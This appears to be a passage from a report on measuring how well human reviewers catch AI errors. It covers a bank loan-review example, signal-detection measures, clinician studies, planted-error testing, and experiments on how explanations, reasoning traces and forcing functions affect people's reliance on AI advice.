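The reviewer is no better than before and still accepts over half of the errors. The 3.7% is low almost entirely because the system is accurate, since only 5% of the outputs would have been wrong if she had accepted them all. A bank that reported only the 3.7% would wrongly appear to have excellent oversight.

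Her rejections add more errors than they remove. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and she catches 23 of them. She also rejects about 238 of the 950 correct ones, so her review increases the number of errors from 50 to about 265. With these acceptance rates, she reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than 35% of the time. Her rates would probably change with the system, because people tend to accept more recommendations from one that is usually right. The bank should therefore measure *H* and *F* at the error rate she actually faces.

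### Telling right from wrong and being ready to accept

A reviewer can lower *F* simply by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates this from a real improvement in judgement. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how sound it is. Correct outputs look sounder on average, but the two groups overlap, and she accepts whatever looks sound enough to pass her threshold. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

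d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the reviewer who accepts 75% and 54%, d′ is 0.67 − 0.10, or 0.57. According to *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), a d′ of zero means a person can't tell the two groups apart, and the threshold is a separate quantity. The table shows the results that different combinations of d′ and threshold would produce for 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong.

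| Reviewer | Accepts correct outputs | Accepts wrong outputs | d′ | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 95% | 86% | 0.6 | 91 |
| The reviewer above | 75% | 54% | 0.6 | 265 |
| Rejects most things | 39% | 20% | 0.6 | 590 |
| Much better judgement | 90% | 25% | 2.0 | 108 |
| The same judgement, but overrides only when nearly sure | 99.3% | 68% | 2.0 | 41 |

The reviewers in the top three rows are equally good at recognising errors and differ only in how readily they accept outputs. The reviewer in the last two rows has much better judgement, but she still adds errors until she raises her standard for overriding. She then accepts 68% of the wrong outputs, but this is the only case in the table where review reduces the number of errors. If a wrongful refusal does more harm than a bad loan, she should override refusals more readily than this.

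*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task, and similarly divides their shortfall into two parts. One part comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and the other from failing to tell cases apart. The bank could reduce the first by telling reviewers how often the system is wrong, but to reduce the second it would have to improve their evidence or skill.

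Studies that don't make this separation are easy to misread. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

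In a small sample, a reviewer may reject every wrong output or accept every correct one, which makes d′ infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people distinguish AI from human teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before calculating each share. A reviewer who accepts none of 20 wrong outputs then gets an *F* of 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

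### Four studies of clinicians

Some researchers want to measure how much a system changes people's decisions as well as whether people rely on it appropriately. In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues propose a set of measures for this and apply them to four medical studies. They report 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions in total, although the groups they describe add up to 314 people. In every study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI system's output and then made a final diagnosis. Three of the four AI systems were simulations with a preset accuracy.

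Their *influence index* is

agreement between the final decision and the AI − agreement between the first decision and the AI,

with both terms adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. It is positive if people moved towards the system's answers.

| Study | Clinicians and cases | Final agreement with the AI | Decisions changed | Influence index | Net share of decisions improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
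| Knee MRI scans | 12 people, 120 cases | 71% | 6% | 0.00 | 1% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 people, 20 cases | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 7% |
| Spine X-rays | 7 people, 12 cases | 72% | 24% | 0.27 | 9% |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 people, up to 90 cases | 81% | 8% | 0.13 | 3% |

(The last column multiplies the share of decisions changed by the balance of changes for better and for worse, both of which the paper reports.)

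The MRI and X-ray groups agreed with the AI about equally often, but the X-ray group changed four times as many decisions. Most of the agreement in the MRI study existed before the radiologists saw any advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the odds that they ignored the advice were about seven times the odds that they accepted it. Campagner and colleagues' score for appropriate reliance was slightly better for the endoscopy group (0.51) than for the X-ray group (0.46), even though the X-ray group's decisions improved more.

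The influence index rises whether people move towards right answers or wrong ones. In the X-ray study, the less confident clinicians had an index of 0.46, against 0.16 for the more confident ones, but they changed slightly more decisions for the worse than for the better. A bank would need to know whether the changes improved decisions, as well as how large they were.

Campagner and colleagues also report that appropriate reliance was below the level expected by chance in three of the four studies. The scoring method may explain this more than the clinicians' behavior does. When a person and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the person becomes more confident. A radiologist who was already certain can't become more confident, so her correct decision isn't counted as appropriate. The chance level is calculated as if confidence never stays the same.

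Another of the paper's measures estimates how many decisions people must make with the AI to avoid one error. For MRI scans the paper gives 19, but the net improvement of 1% means roughly one error avoided in 90 decisions. The 19 comes from a formula that first converts the improvement into a multiple of the variation between clinicians. A count of the decisions improved and worsened would be easier to interpret.

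The differences between the studies are uncertain. The X-ray results are based on 84 decisions, and the MRI influence index is zero overall but positive in every subgroup. Campagner and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy or correct for their many comparisons. They present the studies mainly as illustrations and advise others to choose a few measures that suit their purpose. Their strongest point is that a high agreement rate doesn't show that the AI affected anybody's decision.

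### Testing a live review process

Experimental results may not apply to the bank's staff. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that research on reliance largely neglects realistic decision settings. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis. The bank therefore has to test its own reviewers with their usual screen and two-minute time limit.

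Planting errors is the quickest way to measure *F*, because the bank knows which recommendations are wrong. Two benchmarks for AI systems that review scientific papers show how to do it well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes making one clean copy of each paper and three copies with errors, which range from subtle to blatant. The clean copies reveal false alarms, and spreading 12 errors over three copies avoids an unnatural number in any one copy. The bank could likewise give one reviewer a sound refusal and another the same refusal with an outdated debt added. A subtle error might involve a repaid loan on page 31 of the file, and a blatant one might involve another person's payslip.

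Planted errors reveal little if they are too easy to find. The first attempt at planting 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) produced mistakes so basic that AI models found them immediately. Creating harder ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Some of the bank's planted errors should therefore be omissions, such as a missing check for exceptions. The bank can make its planted errors more realistic by basing them on past complaints and corrections.

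It also helps to have reviewers judge some planted cases without any recommendation. If they notice the repaid loan in 80% of files when working alone but in only 40% when the screen shows "refuse", they have the skill, but the recommendation is leading them to miss the loan. If they notice it in 40% of files either way, they need better evidence, more time or more training.

To find out how often the real system is wrong, the bank needs a *blind second review*, because planted errors can't show this. In a blind review, a colleague assesses a random sample of real cases without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. But the colleague may make the same mistakes as the system. In Berger and colleagues' data, when one person correctly disagreed with the AI, a second person working independently rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The bank should therefore settle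 disagreements with new evidence, such as an up-to-date register entry, instead of a majority vote. It should also check some cases where everyone agreed.

### How many cases the test needs

A blind review takes a long time when errors are rare. In the month when the reviewer reversed 30 wrong refusals and 40 correct ones out of 1,000, a colleague could recheck all 70 overrides, but rechecking the 930 refusals she accepted would take 155 hours at ten minutes each. Suppose he checks 200 of those at random and finds 4 errors. The best estimate is that she missed 19 errors and caught 30 of 49, or 61%. But with a sample this small, she could easily have missed anywhere from 5 to 47, so her real catch rate might be anywhere from 39% to 86%.

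Planted errors give a more precise answer for less work. To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the bank needs about

n = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

planted errors. For a rate near 50% and a margin of ten percentage points, that is 96. If one file in 20 contains a planted error, a reviewer who handles 200 files a day will see 96 of them in about ten working days. At one file in 100, which is closer to the conditions of a good system, it takes 48 days. Ten reviewers could finish ten times sooner, but the result would then describe the team and not any one of them.

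Even if a blind review of *n* random cases finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n. To show that fewer than one decision in 500 is wrong, a bank would need to review around 1,500 cases and find no errors.

### Protecting applicants and reviewers during the test

A planted case must not affect a real person. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test becomes an incident if its failure can change a live system. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test could not run even when testers approved them, and the bank likewise has to stop the letters for planted refusals from being sent. A careful reviewer may also phone the applicant to ask about the car loan, so the bank has to make sure that one of its staff answers, not a former customer whose file it reused. Invented files avoid this problem and the privacy problem, though they may look less convincing.

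The bank should also treat the reviewers fairly. It can tell them in advance that tests take place, what it records and who sees the results, but not exactly when a test will happen, because that would spoil it. After a test, it should show them the planted cases they missed. Punishing individuals for missed errors would give them a reason to reject anything doubtful, which would harm real applicants whose approvals they overturn. A small number of planted cases per person also measures performance too imprecisely to justify discipline.

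Reviewing test files delays decisions for real applicants, which is another reason for the bank to decide beforehand how many it needs and what result would make it change the process. A blind second review creates a more pressing duty, because it finds errors in real applicants' cases. If the colleague discovers that a man refused a loan last week had repaid his car loan, the bank has to reopen his case as well as count the missed error.

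## What seeing the reasoning does to people's trust

The bank could use these measures to test whether the five steps on the screen help its reviewer. It would show her some refusals with the steps and others with only the word "refuse", then compare how often she accepts right and wrong recommendations in each case. Researchers have run many experiments like this, and their results conflict. Explanations often make people more willing to accept an answer, but their effect on how well people tell right answers from wrong ones seems to depend on the task, the reader and the kind of mistake.

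### Experiments with simpler explanations

Before language models wrote out their reasoning, an explanation was usually highlighted words or a list showing how much each factor counted. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model weighed each feature, and others saw only its estimate. People who saw the weights of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely. They were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

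In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

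### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how reasoning traces affect trust. They gave high school graduates physics, chemistry and maths problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The graduates knew enough to follow an argument about such a problem, but most could not solve one themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

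The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw the full reasoning trace. A third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, written by a different model that had been told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer, also written by that second model.

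| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 40.9% |

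(The d′ values, which measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, follow from the two acceptance rates.)

According to the paper's abstract, traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. The abstract describes two-sided arguments as the only format that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

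The figures fit this description for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by 4, but not for traces. People who saw the trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, improved as much as that of people who saw arguments for both sides. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

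Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided arguments increased *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They attribute that group's result to the participants' limited knowledge, but random assignment should have made knowledge similar in every group, so it doesn't explain the difference.

Part of the paper's warning still holds, because people accepted more than half of the wrong answers with or without the trace. The trace helped them recognise correct answers, but the bank employs a reviewer mainly to catch wrong ones.

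### What 200 judgements per group can show

Each group made about 200 judgements, half of them about wrong answers. That is enough to detect only large effects, and the paper's main text gives no margins of error. If every judgement were independent, the margins would be roughly these:

| Comparison with the answer alone | Measured difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Traces: right answers accepted | +15 points | +2 to +28 |
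| Traces: wrong answers accepted | 0 points | −14 to +14 |
| Both sides: wrong answers accepted | −7 points | −21 to +7 |
| Traces: d′ | +0.42 | −0.09 to +0.93 |
| Both sides: d′ | +0.38 | −0.13 to +0.89 |

Only the first range excludes zero. The real ranges are wider, because each person made eight of the judgements and four of the problems were the same for everyone, so one gullible participant or one misleading problem could shift a group's result. A study would need about 730 judgements of wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 54.2% to 46.9%. At four per person, that is more than 180 people per group instead of 25.

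So the experiment can't show that two-sided arguments reduce acceptance of wrong answers, or that traces have no effect on it. It is weak evidence that explanations of some kind helped these participants, who had little other information to rely on.

The results also varied with what people said they knew. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 47% of the bare answers correctly, compared with 59% of answers with a trace and 57% of those with arguments for both sides. When they said they knew the solution, they did best with bare answers, judging 80% correctly, compared with 64% with a trace and 62% with both sides. Someone who already has the right answer only needs to compare it with the AI's, and reading an explanation can make her change her mind. But some of these subgroups were probably tiny (the unrounded figure for both sides, 61.5%, is what 8 out of 13 would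 give), so the reversal may be due to chance.

### Feeling that an explanation helped

Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments, but only 57% of the traces, had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Yet the one-sided arguments could not show how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer, because they came from a model that had played no part in producing it.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. An awkward trace may mean that the model was struggling, in which case people were right to be suspicious. A loan reviewer's feeling that she has followed the reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the refusal is right. A bank that chose its display by asking staff which was clearest could easily choose the most persuasive one instead.

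### Arguments for and against

Two-sided arguments are appealing because a reviewer who sees only reasons for a refusal has to think of the objections herself. But in the experiment, the model had to give objections whether or not it had found anything wrong. In the paper's example, the answer to a calculus problem is right, and the case against it lists mistakes somebody could have made, such as forgetting to divide by two, a warning that applies to many correct calculations.

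Objections like this may just make people more cautious. Two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 7 points compared with traces. But they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones compared with the answer alone, which caution alone would not explain. The groups were so small that either pattern could be due to chance.

At the bank, the reviewer would soon stop reading "the register may be out of date", because it would be true of every refusal. "The register entry for the car loan is a month old, and the file contains a newer letter from the lender" would show her which document to check. Palod and colleagues did not compare general objections with specific ones, but they cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies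 reduced reliance on wrong ones. This suggests that an objection will help more if it gives the reviewer something to check.

### Which errors people notice in the reasoning

An answer can be right even when the reasoning for it is flawed, so Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked people about the reasoning itself. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI system's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers checked that the original reasoning was sound, then in some cases removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

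Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 15.5% | | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

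(The d′ values compare each row with the reports of errors in sound reasoning.)

People found missing steps much harder to notice than the other errors. A reader has to know what should have been there to notice a missing step, whereas contradictions and inventions are visible on the page. The error with the repaid car loan was a missing step, because the system never checked whether the loans were still open.

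Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models. About 56–68% of the texts, depending on the model, were missing at least one step. GPT-5.2, one of the six models, classified the texts, and two people who reviewed a sample agreed with each other 92% of the time.

People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who noticed an error gave it an average of 1.99. Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, but distrust may also have led them to notice it, since someone who dislikes the verdict has a reason to look for faults.

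The results for right and wrong verdicts support this second explanation. Park and colleagues gave half the cases a verdict that contradicted the one in the source dataset. When the reasoning was otherwise sound, 27% of people reported an error if the verdict was wrong, compared with 4% if it was right. When steps were missing, the figures were 48% and 31%. People may have taken their disagreement with the verdict as evidence that the reasoning was flawed. That is not always a mistake, since reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion often has a flaw.

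This way of reading is risky at the bank because the refusal looks reasonable. A reviewer who sees a debt ratio of 40% and a ceiling of 35% has no reason to object, so she may read the steps less critically than she would if the verdict surprised her.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also changed how certain the reasoning sounded. Some versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", others used "clearly" and "without doubt", and the rest kept the original wording. Of the people who read the hedged versions, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 40.5% for the confident versions. Trust and agreement hardly changed.

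This suggests confident wording makes people less likely to object, but it may not make them worse at finding errors. The three percentages appear to include cases with sound reasoning. Their average of about 46% is close to the 48% average across all four rows of the previous table and well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer objections to sound reasoning. The researchers report that the effect was largest for missing steps, where the bank would most like to avoid it.

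The bank could remove "clearly" from what the reviewer sees without losing anything. It should be more careful about adding "perhaps" everywhere, because she can't use a hedge that appears on every case to identify the doubtful ones.

### What the moral cases leave open

The experiment can't show whether seeing reasoning is better than seeing none, because every participant saw some. It probably also overstates how many errors people notice in ordinary use, because participants were asked whether there was an error, which prompted them to look for one. A loan reviewer, by contrast, is only asked to accept or reject. The question may also have caused some of the false alarms.

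Moral cases also differ from loan cases because reasonable people can disagree about whether someone behaved badly, so it may be sensible to agree with the AI even after spotting a flaw in its reasoning. A missing step in a moral argument can also be too obvious to mention, so some of the 60% who reported no error may have noticed the gap and thought it didn't matter. When a loan refusal depends on an unchecked debt, the omission can't be excused as obvious, and the reviewer can look up the debt. The ranking of error types is therefore more useful to the bank than the exact percentages.

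### Persuasive reasons for rejection

A written explanation may do more harm when it contradicts a person's own judgment. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, summarises an experiment by researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In the experiment, 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition. Some worked without AI, while others saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, either alone or with a written explanation.

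The AI's recommendations brought evaluators' decisions closer to those of a panel of four experts, but only when the recommendations came without explanations. Evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both groups, so the explanations seem to have changed which recommendations they followed more than how many. Evaluators who saw explanations followed more of the recommendations to reject, and they turned down more entries that the experts wanted to keep.

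A refusal explained in five tidy steps might affect the loan reviewer the same way, by giving her a ready justification for the cautious choice. But Okoone's summary gives no error rates, so the effect could be small. "Correct" also meant only that the experts agreed, and experts can be wrong about which early ideas will succeed. The bank has better evidence, because it can check whether the car loan is open.

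Explanations can also mislead by what they emphasise. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which an AI system predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words about the job, and others saw explanations that highlighted words about gender. Those who saw the gender explanations overrode the system 4.5 percentage points more often, but their overrides were no more accurate. Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than having no explanation.

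People who saw job-related words often assumed that the system had no gender bias. The loan reviewer could likewise wrongly assume that her system has no postcode bias if her screen mentions only debts and income.

### When trust and responsibility shift to the system

An explanation could increase overreliance by making the system seem competent, or by making people feel that the decision is no longer theirs. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), looked for both effects in an experiment with 200 people. Each person judged whether twelve used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. Of the 200, 102 also saw how much a few features of the car had influenced the system's answer. The system was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its data so that it was right only half the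 time.

Over the twelve cases, each person on average abandoned a right answer for wrong advice about once and corrected a wrong answer by following right advice 0.6 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. People who found the system more transparent considered it more competent and gave it more responsibility for the outcome. People with either attitude tended to follow more wrong advice. Once the researchers accounted for these attitudes, people who found the system more transparent followed less wrong advice.

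Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency both helps people think critically and makes them complacent. This is plausible, but the experiment randomised only whether people saw the explanations. The researchers used a questionnaire after the task to measure how people felt about the system. Someone who had followed the advice several times might have called the system competent to justify doing so, which would produce the same correlations.

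The randomised comparison gave much weaker results. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with the number of harmful switches, or roughly 0.3 more per person over twelve cars. With 200 people, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The correlation with helpful switches was even smaller, at 0.039. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that the explanations changed how people used the advice.

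### Showing where the system tends to be wrong

The bank could tell its reviewer how reliable the system is on similar cases, instead of how it reached its answer. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people who judged whether someone earned more or less than $80,000. Each person judged ten practice cases and then forty scored ones, and learned after each case whether they had been right. The AI system was right 80% of the time.

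| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer, and that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its answer, and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer, and how often it is right about similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly above the 80% they would have got by accepting every AI answer, a baseline that reviewers in many experiments fail to beat. The overall accuracy figure helped less, probably because it was the same for every case, so people couldn't use it to decide which answers to doubt.

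The case-by-case figures could also mislead people. The researchers chose the AI's wrong answers so that half had a figure below 80% and half had one above. The table shows how seeing the figures changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with seeing its answer alone.

| Figure shown | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | × 2.1 | × 0.61 | × 2.8 |
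| Accuracy on similar people | × 2.2 | × 0.55 | × 1.9 |

Suppose people would otherwise follow 80% of the AI's wrong answers. Showing the AI's accuracy on similar people would lower this to about 69% when that accuracy is low and raise it to about 88% when it is high. People would follow fewer wrong answers overall only if the accuracy shown was low for more than about 43% of those answers. Behzad and colleagues set that share at half. It might be higher or lower in a real system, and the bank can measure it by checking past errors.

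In the earlier example, the loan system is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones. Seeing "70%" would give the reviewer a good reason to check a self-employed applicant's case more carefully. But the man with the repaid car loan is salaried, so she would see "95%" and be more likely to accept the wrong refusal. An accuracy figure based on the age of the register data would help him more than one based on his type of employment.

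In an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020), cited by Palod and colleagues, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but did not improve their decisions. Behzad and colleagues gave their participants immediate feedback, which may have taught them how to use the figures, whereas a loan reviewer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

### What people do in ordinary conversations

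People in ordinary conversations with AI aren't told that some of the answers are wrong. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 AI answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. In about 369,000 of these pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for it or disputed it 28.7% of the time, and otherwise carried on.

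Users asked for support and disagreed slightly more often when answers expressed uncertainty. In one collection of conversations, reasoning traces were more strongly associated with users disputing the answer than with users asking for support, while the other collection showed the reverse. The two collections contained different AI systems, users and tasks, any of which could explain the difference.

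Users may have asked more questions because the trace made them suspicious, or because they had chosen a reasoning model for a difficult problem. Some may never have opened the trace. Biswas and Lin did not measure whether users' objections were right, so the study can't show whether traces help people find mistakes.

Users rarely had anything to check. In the released records, about 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. Even allowing for mistakes in the automatic search for such phrases, these mentions were roughly 10 to 20 times as common as web addresses. The records may be missing some sources that users saw at the time.

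### Why the results differ

People can use an explanation better when they can check it. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose exam problems that participants couldn't solve, so a trace could help only by seeming more convincing when the answer was right. In the maze experiments, people could check the highlighted route. The loan reviewer is in between, because she can verify a debt but not a forecast that someone will default. The results from the exam problems are therefore a better guide to how she would treat a default score than to how she would treat the five steps.

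Expertise matters mainly because it can give people their own answer to compare with the AI's. The few participants who knew how to solve an exam problem seemed to do best with no explanation. The innovation evaluators were experienced, but nobody can look up whether an early idea will succeed, and a fluent argument could still sway them. An experienced loan reviewer will know that registers are slow to show repayments, but her experience may not help her judge whether an applicant's new business will last.

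The kind of error matters too. Reasoning will look more useful in an experiment with planted contradictions than in one with planted omissions, even with the same readers.

Finally, the results depend on how often the system is right. An explanation that makes people accept more of everything improves their decisions if the system is usually right and worsens them if it is usually wrong. Palod and colleagues' acceptance rates give these overall accuracies at four levels of system accuracy:

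| What people saw with the answer | System right 20% of the time | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Argument for it | 48% | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Full trace | 52% | 60% | 69% | 74% |
| Arguments for and against | 56% | 60% | 65% | 67% |

With a system that is right half the time, traces and two-sided arguments work equally well. With a very poor system, two-sided arguments work best, and the one-sided argument is slightly worse than showing nothing. With a good system, even the one-sided argument works better than two-sided ones, because accepting is usually the right choice. These comparisons show how two careful experiments could rank the same displays differently. They are not forecasts, because people would adjust as they learned how reliable the system was.

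Before choosing a display, the bank has to decide how much worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject a correct one. If 5% of its recommendations are wrong, then at these rates a reviewer shown two-sided arguments would catch three or four more errors per thousand recommendations than one shown traces, but would also reject about 69 more correct recommendations. Two-sided arguments are therefore worth using only if accepting a wrong recommendation does at least about twenty times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

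## Training, prompts and second opinions that help reviewers catch errors

Most of the displays in these experiments left people accepting many wrong answers. Besides changing the display, the bank could make its reviewer decide before she sees the AI's "refuse" recommendation, train her, warn her about doubtful recommendations, or have a colleague or another AI system check the file. All of these take time or money, and any of them could make her reject more correct recommendations.

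### Judging the case first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely make the effort to think through each AI recommendation. Instead, they form a general impression of the system's competence and use that to decide whether to follow it. An explanation can improve that impression regardless of what it says. To interrupt this habit, Buçinca and colleagues propose *cognitive forcing functions*, which are measures that make people think at the moment of decision. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

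In one experiment, 199 people saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One group had no help. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI system's suggestions with an explanation, and one of these also saw the system's confidence when it was low. Each of the other three groups faced a different forcing function, which made them choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

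People in the forcing groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the explanations immediately, but they still followed some in cases they would have got right on their own. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who already liked effortful thinking gained the most. A bank that introduced such a step could therefore expect complaints, and might see the least improvement in the reviewers who worry it most.

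A trial with doctors was less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI system's answer before they heard each recording. The others classified the sound first, then saw the answer and could change their minds. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but during the trial it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

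Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer made no difference overall, and in the last block it seemed to lower accuracy. Doctors who judged first got 52% of those cases right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Since the system was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, doctors who judged first agreed with the AI's wrong answer in 48% of cases, and the others did so in 35%.

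That reversal is weak evidence against judging first. With 24 doctors in each group, the 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. The researchers also paired each sound in the last block with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken, so the result may reflect how people handled the mismatch. The trial does show that an independent judgement didn't protect these doctors. The doctors' unaided accuracy did not measurably decline over the four blocks, but from the second block on, doctors with the AI scored below that unaided level.

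One reason may be the system's stated accuracy of 96%. A doctor might believe that figure and be right about 80% of heart sounds herself. If her mistakes and the system's are unrelated, the system is right and she is wrong in 19.2% of cases (0.96 × 0.20), while she is right and it is wrong in 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). She should therefore expect the system to be right in six out of seven disagreements, so it makes sense for her to switch to its answer. Once the system's accuracy has dropped to 50%, she is right in four out of five disagreements and should keep her own answer. By judging first, she can see that they disagree, but not who is more likely to be right.

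Both groups heard the 96% figure, so it can't explain the gap between them. It may explain why so few doctors suspected the system. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable, and when asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. Schlicker and colleagues found that doctors lost confidence in their own diagnoses sooner than they lost trust in the AI. The bank should give its reviewers a recent error rate from its own checks instead of the figure from the supplier's brochure.

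When an AI system works well, it may matter little whether the person or the AI answers first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Accuracy was 85% when the AI answered first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with the usual reference sources. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions if they had first decided without help.

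Judging first also uses up most of the time the system was meant to save. If a full assessment takes ten minutes, the loan reviewer would finish 48 files in an eight-hour day instead of about 200. A 30-second wait would add 100 minutes over 200 files, although she could read while waiting. A quicker version would ask her one question before the recommendation appears, such as whether the file contains anything newer than the register data. This question would have led her to the lender's letter, but the experiments did not test a prompt this narrow.

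### Training reviewers to expect mistakes

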